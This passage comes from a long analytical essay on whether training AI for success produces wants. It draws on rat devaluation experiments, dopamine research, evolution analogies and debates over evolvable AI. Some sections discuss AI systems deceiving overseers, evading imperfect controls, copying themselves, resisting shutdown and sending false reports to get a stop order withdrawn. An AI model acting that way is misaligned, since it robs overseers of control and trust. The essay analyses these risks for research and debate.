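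The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes both of Fabre's colonies. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the wasp that breaks the pattern as more purposeful, because she behaves as though she expects a failed policy to fail again. But they acknowledge that she may only be following a slightly more general rule about when to skip a step. The cricket test can't distinguish these possibilities, because it shows how flexible a wasp is but not whether she acts for the sake of a result.

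### Making the food worthless

Psychologists test whether an animal is pursuing a goal or following a habit by changing how much the result is worth to it. *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) reports the classic experiment. The method, called outcome devaluation, has three stages.

1. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for sugar pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the rats eat some pellets and then receive an injection of lithium chloride, which makes them ill. After several such pairings they eat fewer pellets. A comparison group gets the same pellets and the same injections, but at separate times, so these rats don't connect the two.
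3. The rats return to the lever. Pressing it now delivers nothing, and the experimenters count the presses.

The rats that had come to dislike the pellets pressed less than the comparison group.

Withholding food in the last stage is essential. If pressing still produced pellets, the rats might press less simply because each press brought something nasty. Without food, no press ever led to a pellet they disliked. To press less, a rat has to combine two things it learned separately, that the lever gives pellets and that pellets are bad. If training had merely strengthened pressing, as an update strengthens an action that scored well, the illness would have made no difference, because no press had led to a bad result.

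A milder version lets the animal eat its fill. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, researchers gave mice 45 minutes to drink either the flavoured liquid they had worked for or another flavour. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for than after drinking the other. They had drunk about the same amount either way, so general fullness couldn't explain the difference.

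### When practice makes a habit

More training can change the result. As López, Soto and Bura (2016) note, Adams reported in 1982 that rats with enough training kept pressing after the devaluation, although a later study by Colwill and Triola suggested the opposite. Psychologists call this kind of pressing a habit, a learned response that a situation triggers regardless of what its result is now worth, so the rat keeps pressing for a pellet it would refuse if offered.

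Practice alone doesn't explain when this happens. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reviews experiments in which his laboratory varied the training conditions. In most of them, rats could earn pellets only while a tone was sounding.

| Training | Effect of devaluing the pellets |
|---|---|
| Lever available throughout long sessions, about 360 rewarded presses | No drop in pressing (habit) |
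| 30-second tones, some without a pellet, about 1,054 rewarded presses | Pressing drops (goal-directed) |
| 30-second tones, at least one pellet in every tone | No drop (habit) |
| 30-second tones, pellets in only half of them, same number of rewarded presses as in the row above | Pressing drops (goal-directed) |

The last two rows are the most informative because those groups received the same amount of reward but differed in how predictable it was. Bouton's explanation is that animals pay less attention to what they are doing once they can fully predict its reward. But when the signal was the lever sliding into the box instead of a tone, rats formed habits even with unpredictable rewards.

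In 1985, Dickinson had proposed a different explanation, that habits form when an animal no longer experiences a connection between how much it does and how much it gets. Suppose a pellet becomes available after a random delay averaging 30 seconds, and the next press collects it. A rat pressing at random moments, ten times a minute on average, takes another 6 seconds on average to collect each pellet, so it gets one every 36 seconds. A rat pressing forty times a minute gets one every 31.5 seconds, which is only 14% more food for four times the work. If every tenth press produced a pellet instead, the faster rat would get four times as much food as the slower one.

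On either account, steady conditions favour habit. While conditions stay the same, a habit can earn as many pellets as an action performed for its result, just as the stock of rules worked on the building project until new kinds of obstacle came up. So training for success favours goal-directed behaviour only when conditions vary enough for habits to fail. A habit would work very well for a task of five hundred steps that went the same way every time, so the long-task argument holds only if the tasks are varied as well as long.

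The rat experiments support this conclusion only indirectly. Pressing the lever kept working throughout training, so none of the rats had to find a new way to get the same result. They could also already act for the sake of a result before the experiments began. The experiments therefore show what preserves that ability in a practised action, but not that training could build it in a network that starts with arbitrary numbers.

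Habitual behaviour can also become goal-directed again. Bouton and his colleagues trained rats until pressing was a habit, then gave them an unexpected meal of a different food just before the test. Pressing became sensitive to the devaluation again. Testing rats in a different box from the one where they had formed the habit had the same effect. Bouton concludes that habit learning suppresses the earlier knowledge of what pressing the lever produces, but doesn't erase it. So an animal may act from habit in one place and pursue a goal in another, and testing it only where it acts from habit would not reveal this.

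### When the action prevents the result

In 1990, Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed criteria for saying that an animal acts intentionally. They required experimental evidence that a desire for some result and a belief that the action brings it about combine rationally to produce the action. Devaluation tests for the desire. To test for the belief, experimenters change what the action causes and see whether the animal adjusts.

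A severe way of doing this is to make the action cancel the result. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) describes a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming. It pecked at the signal, although pecking didn't produce the food. The experimenters then changed the rule so that any peck cancelled the food. At first the pigeon pecked on every trial and got nothing, so the signal stopped predicting food and the pecking died away. With no pecks to cancel it, the food came back, the signal predicted it again, and the pigeon started pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

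Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff had objected that an animal in this position might still reasonably believe that its action works. Some chicks that kept approaching a food bowl when they needed to back away still got food about 30% of the time, which might be enough to sustain the belief. Heyes and Dickinson answered that this doesn't fit the pigeon's cycle of stopping and resuming. The pigeon resumed pecking because it had got food by not pecking, which makes no sense if it pecks to get food. Its pecking is better explained as a reaction to a signal of food.

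They also explain that such artificial situations are needed because evolution has fitted animals' reactions to their normal surroundings, where even a mindless reaction will usually look rational. An experimenter can tell a mindless reaction from a goal-directed one only by breaking the normal connection between action and result. Similarly, the CoinRun agent seemed to be looking for the coin when it ran to the right, until someone moved the coin.

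These criteria are stricter than the behavioural sense of wanting, which doesn't require beliefs. They can also give a false negative. Suppose experimenters make hungry rats thirsty instead, expecting this to change how hard the rats work for a sugar solution. The rats' behaviour won't change unless they have drunk the solution while thirsty, because otherwise they haven't learned what it is worth to them in that state. Someone who didn't know this would conclude that the rats were acting regardless of the result, when in fact the experiment had failed to change their desire.

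### Doubts about habits

A similar mistake may explain some of the evidence for habits in people. In an experiment by Tricomi and colleagues, volunteers pressed keys for two snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those with one day of training then pressed less for that snack, but those with three days kept pressing, which resembled the result from rats. However, *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce habits by long training, and two other groups also failed to replicate the snack experiment.

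Those two groups noticed that many of their volunteers had ignored the devaluation even after a single day, and suggested that the task produced habits very quickly. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, offer a simpler explanation. Someone who is full may still want to earn snacks for later, so continuing to work for them can be goal-directed. To avoid this problem, they used money instead and devalued one reward by turning it into a loss. Among 107 students, those with three days of training behaved no more habitually than those with one, and most students in both groups adjusted to the change. Those who didn't adjust were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. When they reanalysed the data from the two earlier research groups, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues again found more apparent habits where the devaluation had been less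 effective.

Long practice doesn't always produce habits in animals either. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that rats working for alcohol still responded to devaluation after at least 100 sessions. The rats earned a reward for every third press on average, so pressing more brought more alcohol, and on Dickinson's account they should have stayed goal-directed. Several researchers have suggested that in people, an ability to override habits could produce the same result. So failing to find habits doesn't show that training never forms them.

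### Wanting without liking

The devaluation test does not show whether a rat that presses for sugar enjoys it. In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought that the chemical messenger dopamine produced the pleasure of a reward and that animals pursued rewards for that pleasure. Many still described dopamine this way through the 1990s. Drugs that block dopamine make animals gradually stop working for food, as though it had stopped tasting good. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Kent Berridge (2018) recalls that he too believed dopamine produced pleasure until his own experiments contradicted it.

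He needed a measure of enjoyment that didn't depend on pursuit, so he used facial expressions. Human babies lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, and rats make similar movements. An experimenter can put a sweet or bitter liquid directly into a rat's mouth, so the rat doesn't have to seek it out. Researchers in this field call these reactions "liking" and the dopamine-driven pull toward a reward "wanting", with both words in quotation marks because neither has to be conscious.

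In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) describe rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in two brain regions central to reward after researchers destroyed it. The rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but they showed the normal "liking" reactions when they received a sweet solution in the mouth. After the experimenters paired the taste with illness, the rats learned to dislike it, gaping and shaking their heads, so they could still register a change in value. Conversely, stimulating the dopamine system made rats eat more eagerly without increasing their "liking" reactions.

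Effort follows the same pattern. According to *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, raising dopamine makes animals work harder for food. Animals with too many dopamine receptors of one type are less willing to work for food, but their "liking" reactions are unchanged.

Later studies in people found that suppressing dopamine reduces how much they report wanting a food or drug, but not how much they report liking it. Some newer drugs for Parkinson's disease stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and Berridge reports that 15% or more of patients on them develop compulsions, such as gambling or shopping, without seeming to enjoy these activities more. The compulsions usually fade when doctors reduce the dose.

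Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The users said both buttons were worthless and insisted they were sampling them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

So pursuit and pleasure have separable causes, at least in brains like these, and how hard an animal works for something is poor evidence of how much it enjoys it. The animals may still feel something. A rat licking its lips may well be enjoying the sugar, and a rat running toward food may feel an urge without pleasure, as people with addictions often do. The cocaine users come closer to showing pursuit without any felt desire, but they were conscious people who chose to take part and knew that one of the buttons might deliver a drug.

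Unlike the facial measure, other measures of how good food tastes, such as how much a rat eats or how it licks a spout, change with dopamine. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* explains the difference by noting that those measures require the rat to approach the food and eat it voluntarily, so they partly measure "wanting". This is reasonable, but the case for unchanged enjoyment then depends heavily on the rats' facial expressions.

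Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, challenges the separation. He argues that specifying a reward once is efficient for evolution, because the same specification makes an animal work for the reward and produces the emotion when it arrives. He also points out that "wanting" in this literature describes an approach to rewards that animals learn by association, as the pigeon learned to approach its signal. If so, the dopamine experiments may concern a different kind of pursuit from the rats' goal-directed pressing, and an animal drawn toward a cue could fail the devaluation test. His argument about evolution is compatible with the rat results, since damage can separate two processes that normally work together.

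## Human evolution: selection for reproduction, and the wants it produced

The rats in these experiments could act to achieve a result before anyone trained them, an ability they inherited through evolution by natural selection. Yudkowsky and Soares, among others, compare training to evolution. In this analogy, selection acts on genes as training acts on a network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. Reproduction corresponds to reward, since both determine which changes last, whether or not the organism or the trained system has any notion of them.

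People who use the analogy draw two conclusions from it. Selection for reproduction produced creatures with wants, so training for success may produce systems with wants. Those creatures mostly want food, warmth and esteem rather than reproduction, so a trained system may want something other than what its developers rewarded. The two conclusions need separate evidence, because an objection to comparing human wants with an AI system's may not affect the observation that selection produces wants at all.

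### How a small advantage spreads

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, uses squirrels as its example. Some ancestral squirrels had a slight instinct to hide nuts, and slightly more of them lived through the winter. Suppose that 51% of the hoarders survived each winter and 50% of the others, and that the survivors bred equally well and passed the instinct on. Then each winter changes the hoarders' share of the population as follows:

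new share = (share × 0.51) / (share × 0.51 + (1 − share) × 0.50)

The ratio of hoarders to other squirrels grows by 2% a year. If hoarders start as 1% of the population, they make up 99% of it after about 464 years.

This formula differs from the one for a training update, but it shares the two features that mattered in the earlier examples. The population shifts toward whichever variant did better, and it doesn't shift when two variants do equally well. A squirrel that buried nuts from blind compulsion and one that buried the same nuts in order to have descendants would leave the same number of young, so selection could not favour either one, just as training could not favour either the coin or the wall.

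### Why a little planning pays

Natural selection has largely filled the world with organisms that follow fixed routines, such as bacteria and plants, which vastly outnumber animals with brains. A fixed routine takes few resources and works while conditions stay the same. When conditions change, the routine fails and the organism has no alternative.

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes some stages between routine and planning. A spider may have about fifty thousand neurons for everything it does, so its web-building probably consists largely of fixed instructions. A beaver has a far bigger brain. If the twigs it picks up are rotten and snap, it can probably learn to expect the same of similar twigs and fetch different ones. This helps the beaver even if it has no plan of the whole dam. Any small improvement in predicting what an action will lead to, or in choosing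 between two actions, gets an animal past some obstacles that would otherwise have stopped it.

Yudkowsky and Soares support this with an argument about energy. Brains use a lot of it, so selection tends to shrink them where they bring no benefit. If flexible behaviour had brought no benefit until an animal reached human intelligence, a mouse's brain would have stayed the size of a spider's. It didn't, so partial flexibility must have been useful all along. This argument is reasonable, though a bigger brain may also help by controlling a bigger body or processing sharper senses.

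The beaver is weaker evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they are speculating about beavers, and a footnote in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* mentions studies that count against this speculation. Beavers plugged holes when they heard running water but ignored visible leaks that the experimenters had silenced. A beaver that wanted a watertight dam would have plugged those too, so at least part of what looks like the pursuit of a dam is a reaction to sound.

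Animals that evolved flexible behaviour independently are better evidence. Octopuses, crows and apes all solve unfamiliar problems to get food, yet the last common ancestor of octopuses and apes lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system. So selection for reproduction produced goal-directed behaviour more than once. It did so in animals that move around and meet varied obstacles, while oak trees reproduce successfully without it. The rat experiments suggested a similar condition, since habits work as well as goals until circumstances change.

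### Sweet foods and contraception

Selection favours only reproduction, but it gave squirrels an urge to bury nuts rather than a desire to reproduce and the ability to work out how. According to *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an animal that worked this out for itself would have to understand winter, food and mating, and how each affects the others. The ancestors of squirrels had to survive the winter long before any of them had a brain capable of that, and an urge to bury nuts required a much smaller change. The urge doesn't work very well. A few studies suggest that squirrels fail to recover more than 70% of their nuts, apparently because they forget where they put them. A squirrel that planned for the spring would presumably choose better hiding places and have more offspring, but selection can only favour variants that already exist.

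The human taste for sugar has a similar history. To want nutritious food as such, people would have needed genes for a concept of nutrition, for knowledge of which foods provide it, and for linking that knowledge to appetite. A direct link between the taste of sugar and pleasure was far easier to evolve. When ripe fruit and honey were the sweetest things around, people who followed the taste got calories they needed. Sweetness was a proxy for nutrition, which was itself a proxy for reproduction. Now that factories can make food sweeter than any fruit, someone who ate only the tastiest things would be less healthy. Yudkowsky and Soares add that this person would also find it harder to attract a mate and have children.

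Contraception is stronger evidence. A person might eat badly out of ignorance, but a couple using contraception know how reproduction works and go to some trouble to prevent pregnancy. If one clinic is closed, they try another. They want to avoid having a child, at least for now, and they pursue that aim with abilities to plan and adapt, which spread because they helped people's ancestors reproduce.

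The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides wrote in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992) that organisms are best thought of as executing adaptations rather than maximising fitness, which is roughly success in leaving descendants. An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped ancestors to reproduce, and organisms go on using it whether or not it still helps. An adaptation can be a want, such as hunger, and executing it can involve flexible behaviour. A hungry person will cook, go to a shop or ask a neighbour for food, without considering how the meal will affect the number of descendants she has.

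Two facts limit what can be concluded from contraception. Many people want children badly enough to go through years of fertility treatment, so humans do want something close to reproduction. Selection also hasn't had time to respond, because the contraceptive pill has been on sale only since 1960, which is two or three generations. Suppose a gene made people want children more, so that its carriers had 2% more of them. By the arithmetic used for the squirrels, it would need about 464 generations, or more than eleven thousand years, to go from 1% of the population to 99%. People's wants stopped leading as reliably to reproduction when conditions changed suddenly, and selection hasn't yet corrected them. Developers who noticed a similar failure could continue training under the new conditions.

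### Whether pursuit needs feeling

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the feelings that come with human wants as incidental. In their account, mammals already had a motivation system that worked through pleasure, and linking food to it was the easiest way for selection to make them collect more calories. A process that began with different machinery could produce the same pursuit by other means, as programmers did when they gave chess engines a score measured in pawns.

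Others think that feelings affect what animals do. In *The Principles of Psychology*, William James argued that if pleasure and pain had no effect on behaviour, nothing would explain why we generally enjoy what is good for us and suffer from what harms us. Burns could just as well feel delightful and breathing agonising. If feelings do guide behaviour, selection could have matched them to what is useful. The physiologist Michel Cabanac later proposed that pleasure is a "common currency" that lets animals compare very different benefits. An animal deciding whether to leave a warm spot to look for food would compare how pleasant each would be. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described patients whose brain injuries had blunted their emotions but left their intelligence largely intact. They could discuss their options sensibly, yet they made disastrous decisions or took extremely long over trivial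 ones.

Even if these writers are right about animals, a machine might compare options in another way. Comparing warmth with food requires a common scale, and a number can provide one. Stockfish, for example, accounts for both an extra pawn and an exposed king in a single score. Damasio's patients may have lost the human way of making comparisons and had no other.

It may also be that only conscious feeling can do this. If so, AI systems without feeling should get stuck on tasks with many competing considerations. They might compare pump suppliers indefinitely, for instance. A system's running a three-year building project well would then be evidence that it had feelings. Either way, a lack of feeling wouldn't make a capable system less persistent, because a system that couldn't persist wouldn't be capable of the task. The dopamine experiments are some evidence against the idea that pursuit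 depends on pleasure.

### Where evolution and training differ

Evolution selects whole organisms. An animal's life produces, in effect, one result, the number of young it leaves, which doesn't show which of its thousands of genes helped. Training calculates a separate adjustment for every parameter. In *The Resource Frame*, an essay revised in January 2026, the engineer Eric Drexler points out that a failed organism contributes only the removal of its genes, whereas even a useless intermediate state of a network provides information about which way to adjust it. A squirrel's knowledge of its hiding places also dies with it, but later models can inherit an earlier model's learned improvements. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares this inheritance to Lamarckian evolution, in which offspring inherit what their parents acquired during life.

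These differences make training faster and more precise than evolution. If anything, that strengthens the case that training can produce wants, because training can find useful mechanisms in fewer trials. But the wants may still not be the intended ones. The CoinRun agent was trained with this kind of precise adjustment, and it learned to run for the wall.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, made a more damaging objection in 2023. The human genome specifies a learning process, including innate circuits that make some experiences rewarding. Each person's wants then develop through learning, in the surroundings where they grow up. The genome could hardly specify behaviour in detail, because its roughly three billion letters would fit into 750 megabytes, while a brain has something like a hundred trillion connections.

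On Pope's account, a child eats ice cream, her innate circuits reward it, and she learns to want more. She isn't taking a policy that evolution trained on fruit and applying it to an unfamiliar food. The equivalent in AI would be developers rewarding a system for doing something bad and getting a system that does it. That can happen, but the analogy is usually meant to illustrate a different failure, in which a system behaves well throughout training and pursues something else when conditions change.

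Pope's objection weakens the inference from human wants to the wants of trained systems, but not the claim that selection produced creatures with wants. It applies less to squirrels, because their urge to bury nuts seems to be largely innate. Defenders of the analogy could also change it, comparing training to learning within a lifetime and the developers' reward to the innate circuits. The evidence is then mixed. People often come to want whatever has rewarded them, but many refuse to try a drug they know would be intensely rewarding, because they care about other things more.

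Natural selection could not adapt human tastes to cheap sugar in advance, but developers can also move the coin, look inside the network and retrain a system that has learned the wrong target. This affects which goals a system pursues more than whether it pursues any, since developers who need long projects finished are unlikely to train a system to give up. Correction also helps only if developers notice the problem. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* argues that developers today resemble natural selection rather than engineers, because they select for behaviour without knowing what mechanisms produce it.

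### Selection for usefulness

Every living thing descends from ancestors that all survived long enough to reproduce. Drexler argues that this made survival a precondition for every other trait. Animals have eyesight, memory and the ability to plan because these helped them stay alive. AI training, by contrast, selects parameters that reduce errors on a task, and developers keep the designs, training methods and data that produce useful systems. Neither process selects for a system's own survival.

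So Drexler expects AI systems by default to have what he calls responsive agency, rather than the standing drives of organisms. A system with responsive agency applies its intelligence to a task when someone gives it one and pursues nothing between tasks. He notes that training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play often, or to play at all, which is certainly true of Stockfish. AI systems also don't need to exist continuously. A single product may start dozens of models for a brief task and then discard them, and copies of a system can pool what they learn even if none of them lasts.

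Drexler accepts that AI systems can and do behave in goal-directed ways. They can acquire this behaviour from training by reward, from designs that maintain a goal over time, or from imitating the people in their training data. He calls this contingent agency, because it depends on conditions that developers can change. He also accepts that a system pursuing a final goal would often have reason to preserve itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who made that argument famous, applied it to systems that pursue final goals, but Drexler complains that later writers dropped this condition.

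He thinks the burden of proof favours him, because his opponents have to show that every sufficiently capable AI will become a dangerous agent, while he needs only one way of building capable AI that avoids this. His proposal resembles an ordinary organisation. Some models draft plans, people choose among them, other models carry out tasks with limited authority and resources, and others monitor the results.

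Drexler is right that ordinary training doesn't score survival, which removes one reason to expect a survival drive. But a system must keep running to earn a reward for finishing a project, so training on long tasks can still strengthen resistance to being stopped unless something penalises it. A system that pursues goals only during a task may still pursue one for three years if the task lasts that long. As for the burden of proof, showing that a safer design exists doesn't show that companies will choose it.

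### The comparison with domestic animals

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich defend a similar view by comparing AI with domestic animals. They were answering the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that AI systems in a competitive market would meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring inherit the difference. Natural selection typically produces selfish creatures, so Hendrycks expected it to make AI systems selfish too.

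Boudry and Friederich reply that a population can meet these conditions and still be a marginal case of Darwinian evolution. In the standard case, small undirected changes build up along separate lines of descent. AI developers borrow from competitors, replace whole designs at once and can at least roughly predict what a change will do. The more foresight directs the process, the less reason there is to expect the results of blind selection.

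Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, a popular version of Boudry's argument, argues that animals are domestic because people control their reproduction. Breeders select strongly against dogs that attack people. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them roam unsupervised. Even fierce competition among dogs to breed can favour gentleness, because people decide which dogs win. Boudry and Friederich expect the same of AI systems as long as people choose them for obedience and helpfulness. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be gravely dangerous if they "go feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision.

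In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry blames much of the fear of AI on confusion between two meanings of "goal". The word can refer to an evolved creature's non-negotiable drives, which stay the same in every context and belong to a self with a deep impulse to survive. It can also refer to a digital system's narrow, programmed target, which depends on context and involves no self. People who hear that a machine has goals in the digital sense may expect it to hoard and dominate as an evolved creature might.

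The warning is fair, but many cases fit neither description. The CoinRun agent's tendency to run for the wall was neither programmed nor evolved over millions of years. A system that spent three years getting a desalination plant built would keep its target through many changes of circumstance, so its behaviour would hardly be narrow or short-sighted, but it might have no self and no impulse to survive. The behavioural sense of "wanting" applies to that system without implying anything about a self.

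### The dispute over evolvable AI

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, that AI might not stay domesticated. They use "evolvable AI" to mean systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution, and they think such systems may appear soon. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment.

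HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives reasons to doubt that experience with breeding animals applies to AI. Breeders selected for traits that didn't affect their control over an animal's reproduction. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which may make the systems better at deceiving people and escaping control. Imperfect controls would increase this risk by favouring systems that evade them, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Manipulation doesn't require great intelligence, since even the rabies virus, which has no brain, manipulates the mammals it infects.

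Boudry answered in a letter to PNAS, and at greater length in the essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* He pointed out that developers have selected chess programs for cognitive ability for decades without making them any harder to control. Müller and his co-authors had objected that anyone can copy and modify a model once its parameters are public, so many people now influence which versions spread. Boudry compared this to the history of crops and dogs, which thousands of breeders shaped without a central plan. He added that companies retrain their models to remove deceptive behaviour when they find it, so deception tends to reduce a model's chances of being copied.

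The chess programs are a weak example because their moves and scores concern only the board. The point about retraining is stronger, but it applies only to deception that companies detect.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry focused on that problem in *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026). They argued that people will have to judge increasingly complex systems "phenotypically", by how they behave, and that this limits testing for rare catastrophic failures. They also cited studies in which existing AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting. They said this copying could make evolution outside human control possible, but didn't claim that the copying itself had evolved. They argued that, with so much at stake, lack of certainty was no reason to delay regulation.

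Boudry replied that breeders had judged animals by their behaviour and appearance for thousands of years without understanding what went on inside them. He also objected to the appeal to precaution, because blocking a technology can do harm too, as he thinks opposition to nuclear power has. Finally, he denied that language models really deceive anyone. A moth with false eyes on its wings has no intentions either, he argued, but its genes spread if the disguise works, whereas the success of a deployed model's deception doesn't affect its future copies.

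Müller and colleagues have the better argument about rare failures. Suppose a system does something disastrous once in 10,000 uses. If its developers test it 1,000 times, there is about a 90% chance that they will see nothing wrong (0.9999^1000 is about 0.90). If people then use it a million times a day, it will fail about a hundred times a day. Few dog breeders ever had to deal with rare failures on this scale. Boudry's point about deception matters less for behaviour, because a false report that persuades an operator to withdraw a stop order has the same effect whether or not the system that wrote it stood to gain.

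The two sides agree more than their exchange suggests. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI systems, and Müller and colleagues accept that breeding under human control differs from evolution in the wild. They disagree mainly about how close AI is to evolving in the wild. In another letter to PNAS, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) ask for measurable thresholds so that regulators can tell when a system has become evolvable enough to need controls.

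### Breeding agents in a simulated market

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, October 2026) tested what selection does to AI agents when people set all the rules. The experiment used populations of 20 agents that answered arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. Every agent used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and they differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that the model receives before each problem. Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

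In one market, a wrong answer cost an agent 500 units. In the other, mistakes cost nothing, but the agent paid one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. The average agent there wrote 309 tokens per problem at first, so it lost 209 units a round and would have been bankrupt by the fifth round. The researchers never told the agents about payments or bankruptcy or gave them feedback, and the agents had no memory of earlier rounds.

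| Population | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens, round 1 | Tokens, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fined for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charged for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Agents replaced at random | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The drop to 10% is striking because that market rewarded short answers, not wrong ones. The model generally needs to write out its working to get such sums right, and later prompts included "You are a silent calculator". Rewording alone doesn't explain the drop, because accuracy in the third population seemed to rise, though the change wasn't statistically significant.

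Pilgrim and colleagues chose a task in which they already knew that length and accuracy went together. Even so, the experiment weakens the reassurance that domestication offers, because people controlled every step of reproduction and still bred in a trait that no customer would want. But selection alone doesn't produce wants when the task doesn't require them. These agents didn't want wrong answers or pursue anything in the market. Each answered one problem at a time and couldn't learn from the result, so persistence across rounds wouldn't have helped it.

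### Persistence without a drive to survive

Defenders of the long-task argument can accept much of what Drexler and Boudry say. Their argument requires only that AI systems persist toward some target while working on it, not that they inherit a drive to survive or want anything between tasks. Boudry and Friederich say that the argument that self-preservation helps with almost any goal is outside the scope of their paper. Elsewhere Boudry quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's slogan for that argument, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead," and calls the argument weak and speculative.

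This answer means the defenders can't assume that a system will resist being switched off. Because the system has no inherited drive, whether it resists depends on its target and on how its developers trained it.

Shepherds have long bred collies for usefulness, much as developers select AI systems. Herding requires persistence, and a good collie will go round a wall, a bog or a stubborn ewe to bring the flock in. Some collies also try to herd children and bicycles, which shepherds didn't breed them to do. But a well-trained collie will lie down on command in the middle of a chase, because shepherds also selected and trained their dogs to stop when told.

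## Language models tested on whether they hold to a goal

Language models are the hardest case for the argument that training for success produces goal-directed behaviour, because they learn from people before anyone rewards them for finishing a task. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, mostly written by people. In that text, detectives who lose one lead look for another, and programmers on help forums try a third fix when the first two fail. A model that predicts such text well can also produce it. Developers then train the model by reward on tasks such as repairing software.

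The Sokoban network started with arbitrary numbers, so it must have learned through reward to replan. When a language-model agent loses its pump supplier and writes to another, it may be doing what people in its training text do, or reward may have strengthened the behaviour because it got tasks finished.

### Imitation and reward

In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler calls imitation "the mimicry channel". He reasons that language models learn to model the thinking of people who value staying alive, seek power and pursue long-term goals, so the models can reproduce these patterns when the context activates them. Anthropic discussed a related idea in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), treating its model Claude as something like a character in a story written by an AI. Drexler thinks the source of such patterns matters because patterns learned from text depend on context and developers can modify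 them, whereas survival and reproduction organise everything about an organism.

Persistence counts as wanting in the behavioural sense whether it comes from imitation or from reward, since an imitated detour still gets round the obstacle. But the source affects what to expect from the next model. If persistence comes from imitation, it should depend heavily on the character the prompt suggests, and more training by reward shouldn't add much to it. If it comes from reward, it should grow with more of that training, especially when the tasks are long and varied.

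To isolate the effect of reward training on persistence, researchers would need two copies of one model. They would train only one by reward on long tasks, then run both in the same agent program with the same goals and obstacles, and count how often each got past an obstacle by another route. The other copy would need a little training in following instructions, because a model trained only to predict text may continue a request instead of carrying it out. The researchers would also have to account for differences in skill, since reward training makes a model better at the tasks whether or not it makes the model more persistent. MIRI's observation that o1 acts more tenaciously than earlier models doesn't show that reward training was the cause, because o1 differed from them in more than one way.

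The closest studies examine narrower behaviours. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) cites experiments by Gandhi and colleagues on base models, which have only learned to predict text. After training by reward, the models differed in how much they checked their work and backtracked from mistakes. Backtracking is at least related to persistence, so this suggests that what a model learned from text affects what behaviour training by reward can produce.

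*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a more controlled design. The researchers gave base models extra training that made a chosen behaviour more or less likely, to see how its starting probability affects the influence of reward. The behaviours were producing a particular quotation and answering a problem correctly. Neither involves getting past obstacles, but researchers could use the same design to study persistence.

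The update rule from the long-task argument shows why the starting probability of persisting would matter. On the 50-step project, with the same exaggerated step size, one update raises that probability from 20% to about 40%, but from 1% to only 1.06%. A policy that never persists doesn't change at all. So human text may supply the persistence that reward then strengthens, and language models may need both the text and the reward.

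### How much of its ability a model uses

A model can fail at a task because it lacks the skill, or because it doesn't use the skill it has. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, which measures how well a goal predicts behaviour, tends to give a low score either way. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to isolate the use of skill. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they score it as follows:

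goal-directedness = (actual result − result of random choices) / (result with full use of its abilities − result of random choices)

A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

In the simplest of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks. It gives commands in text, and a program reports what happens. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high. The model can measure a block any number of times, but each measurement has a typical error of about 10%, so a careful model measures every block several times.

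To find out what the model could achieve, Everitt and colleagues separately asked it to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of that size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. The average height of this builder's towers is the "full use" figure in the formula.
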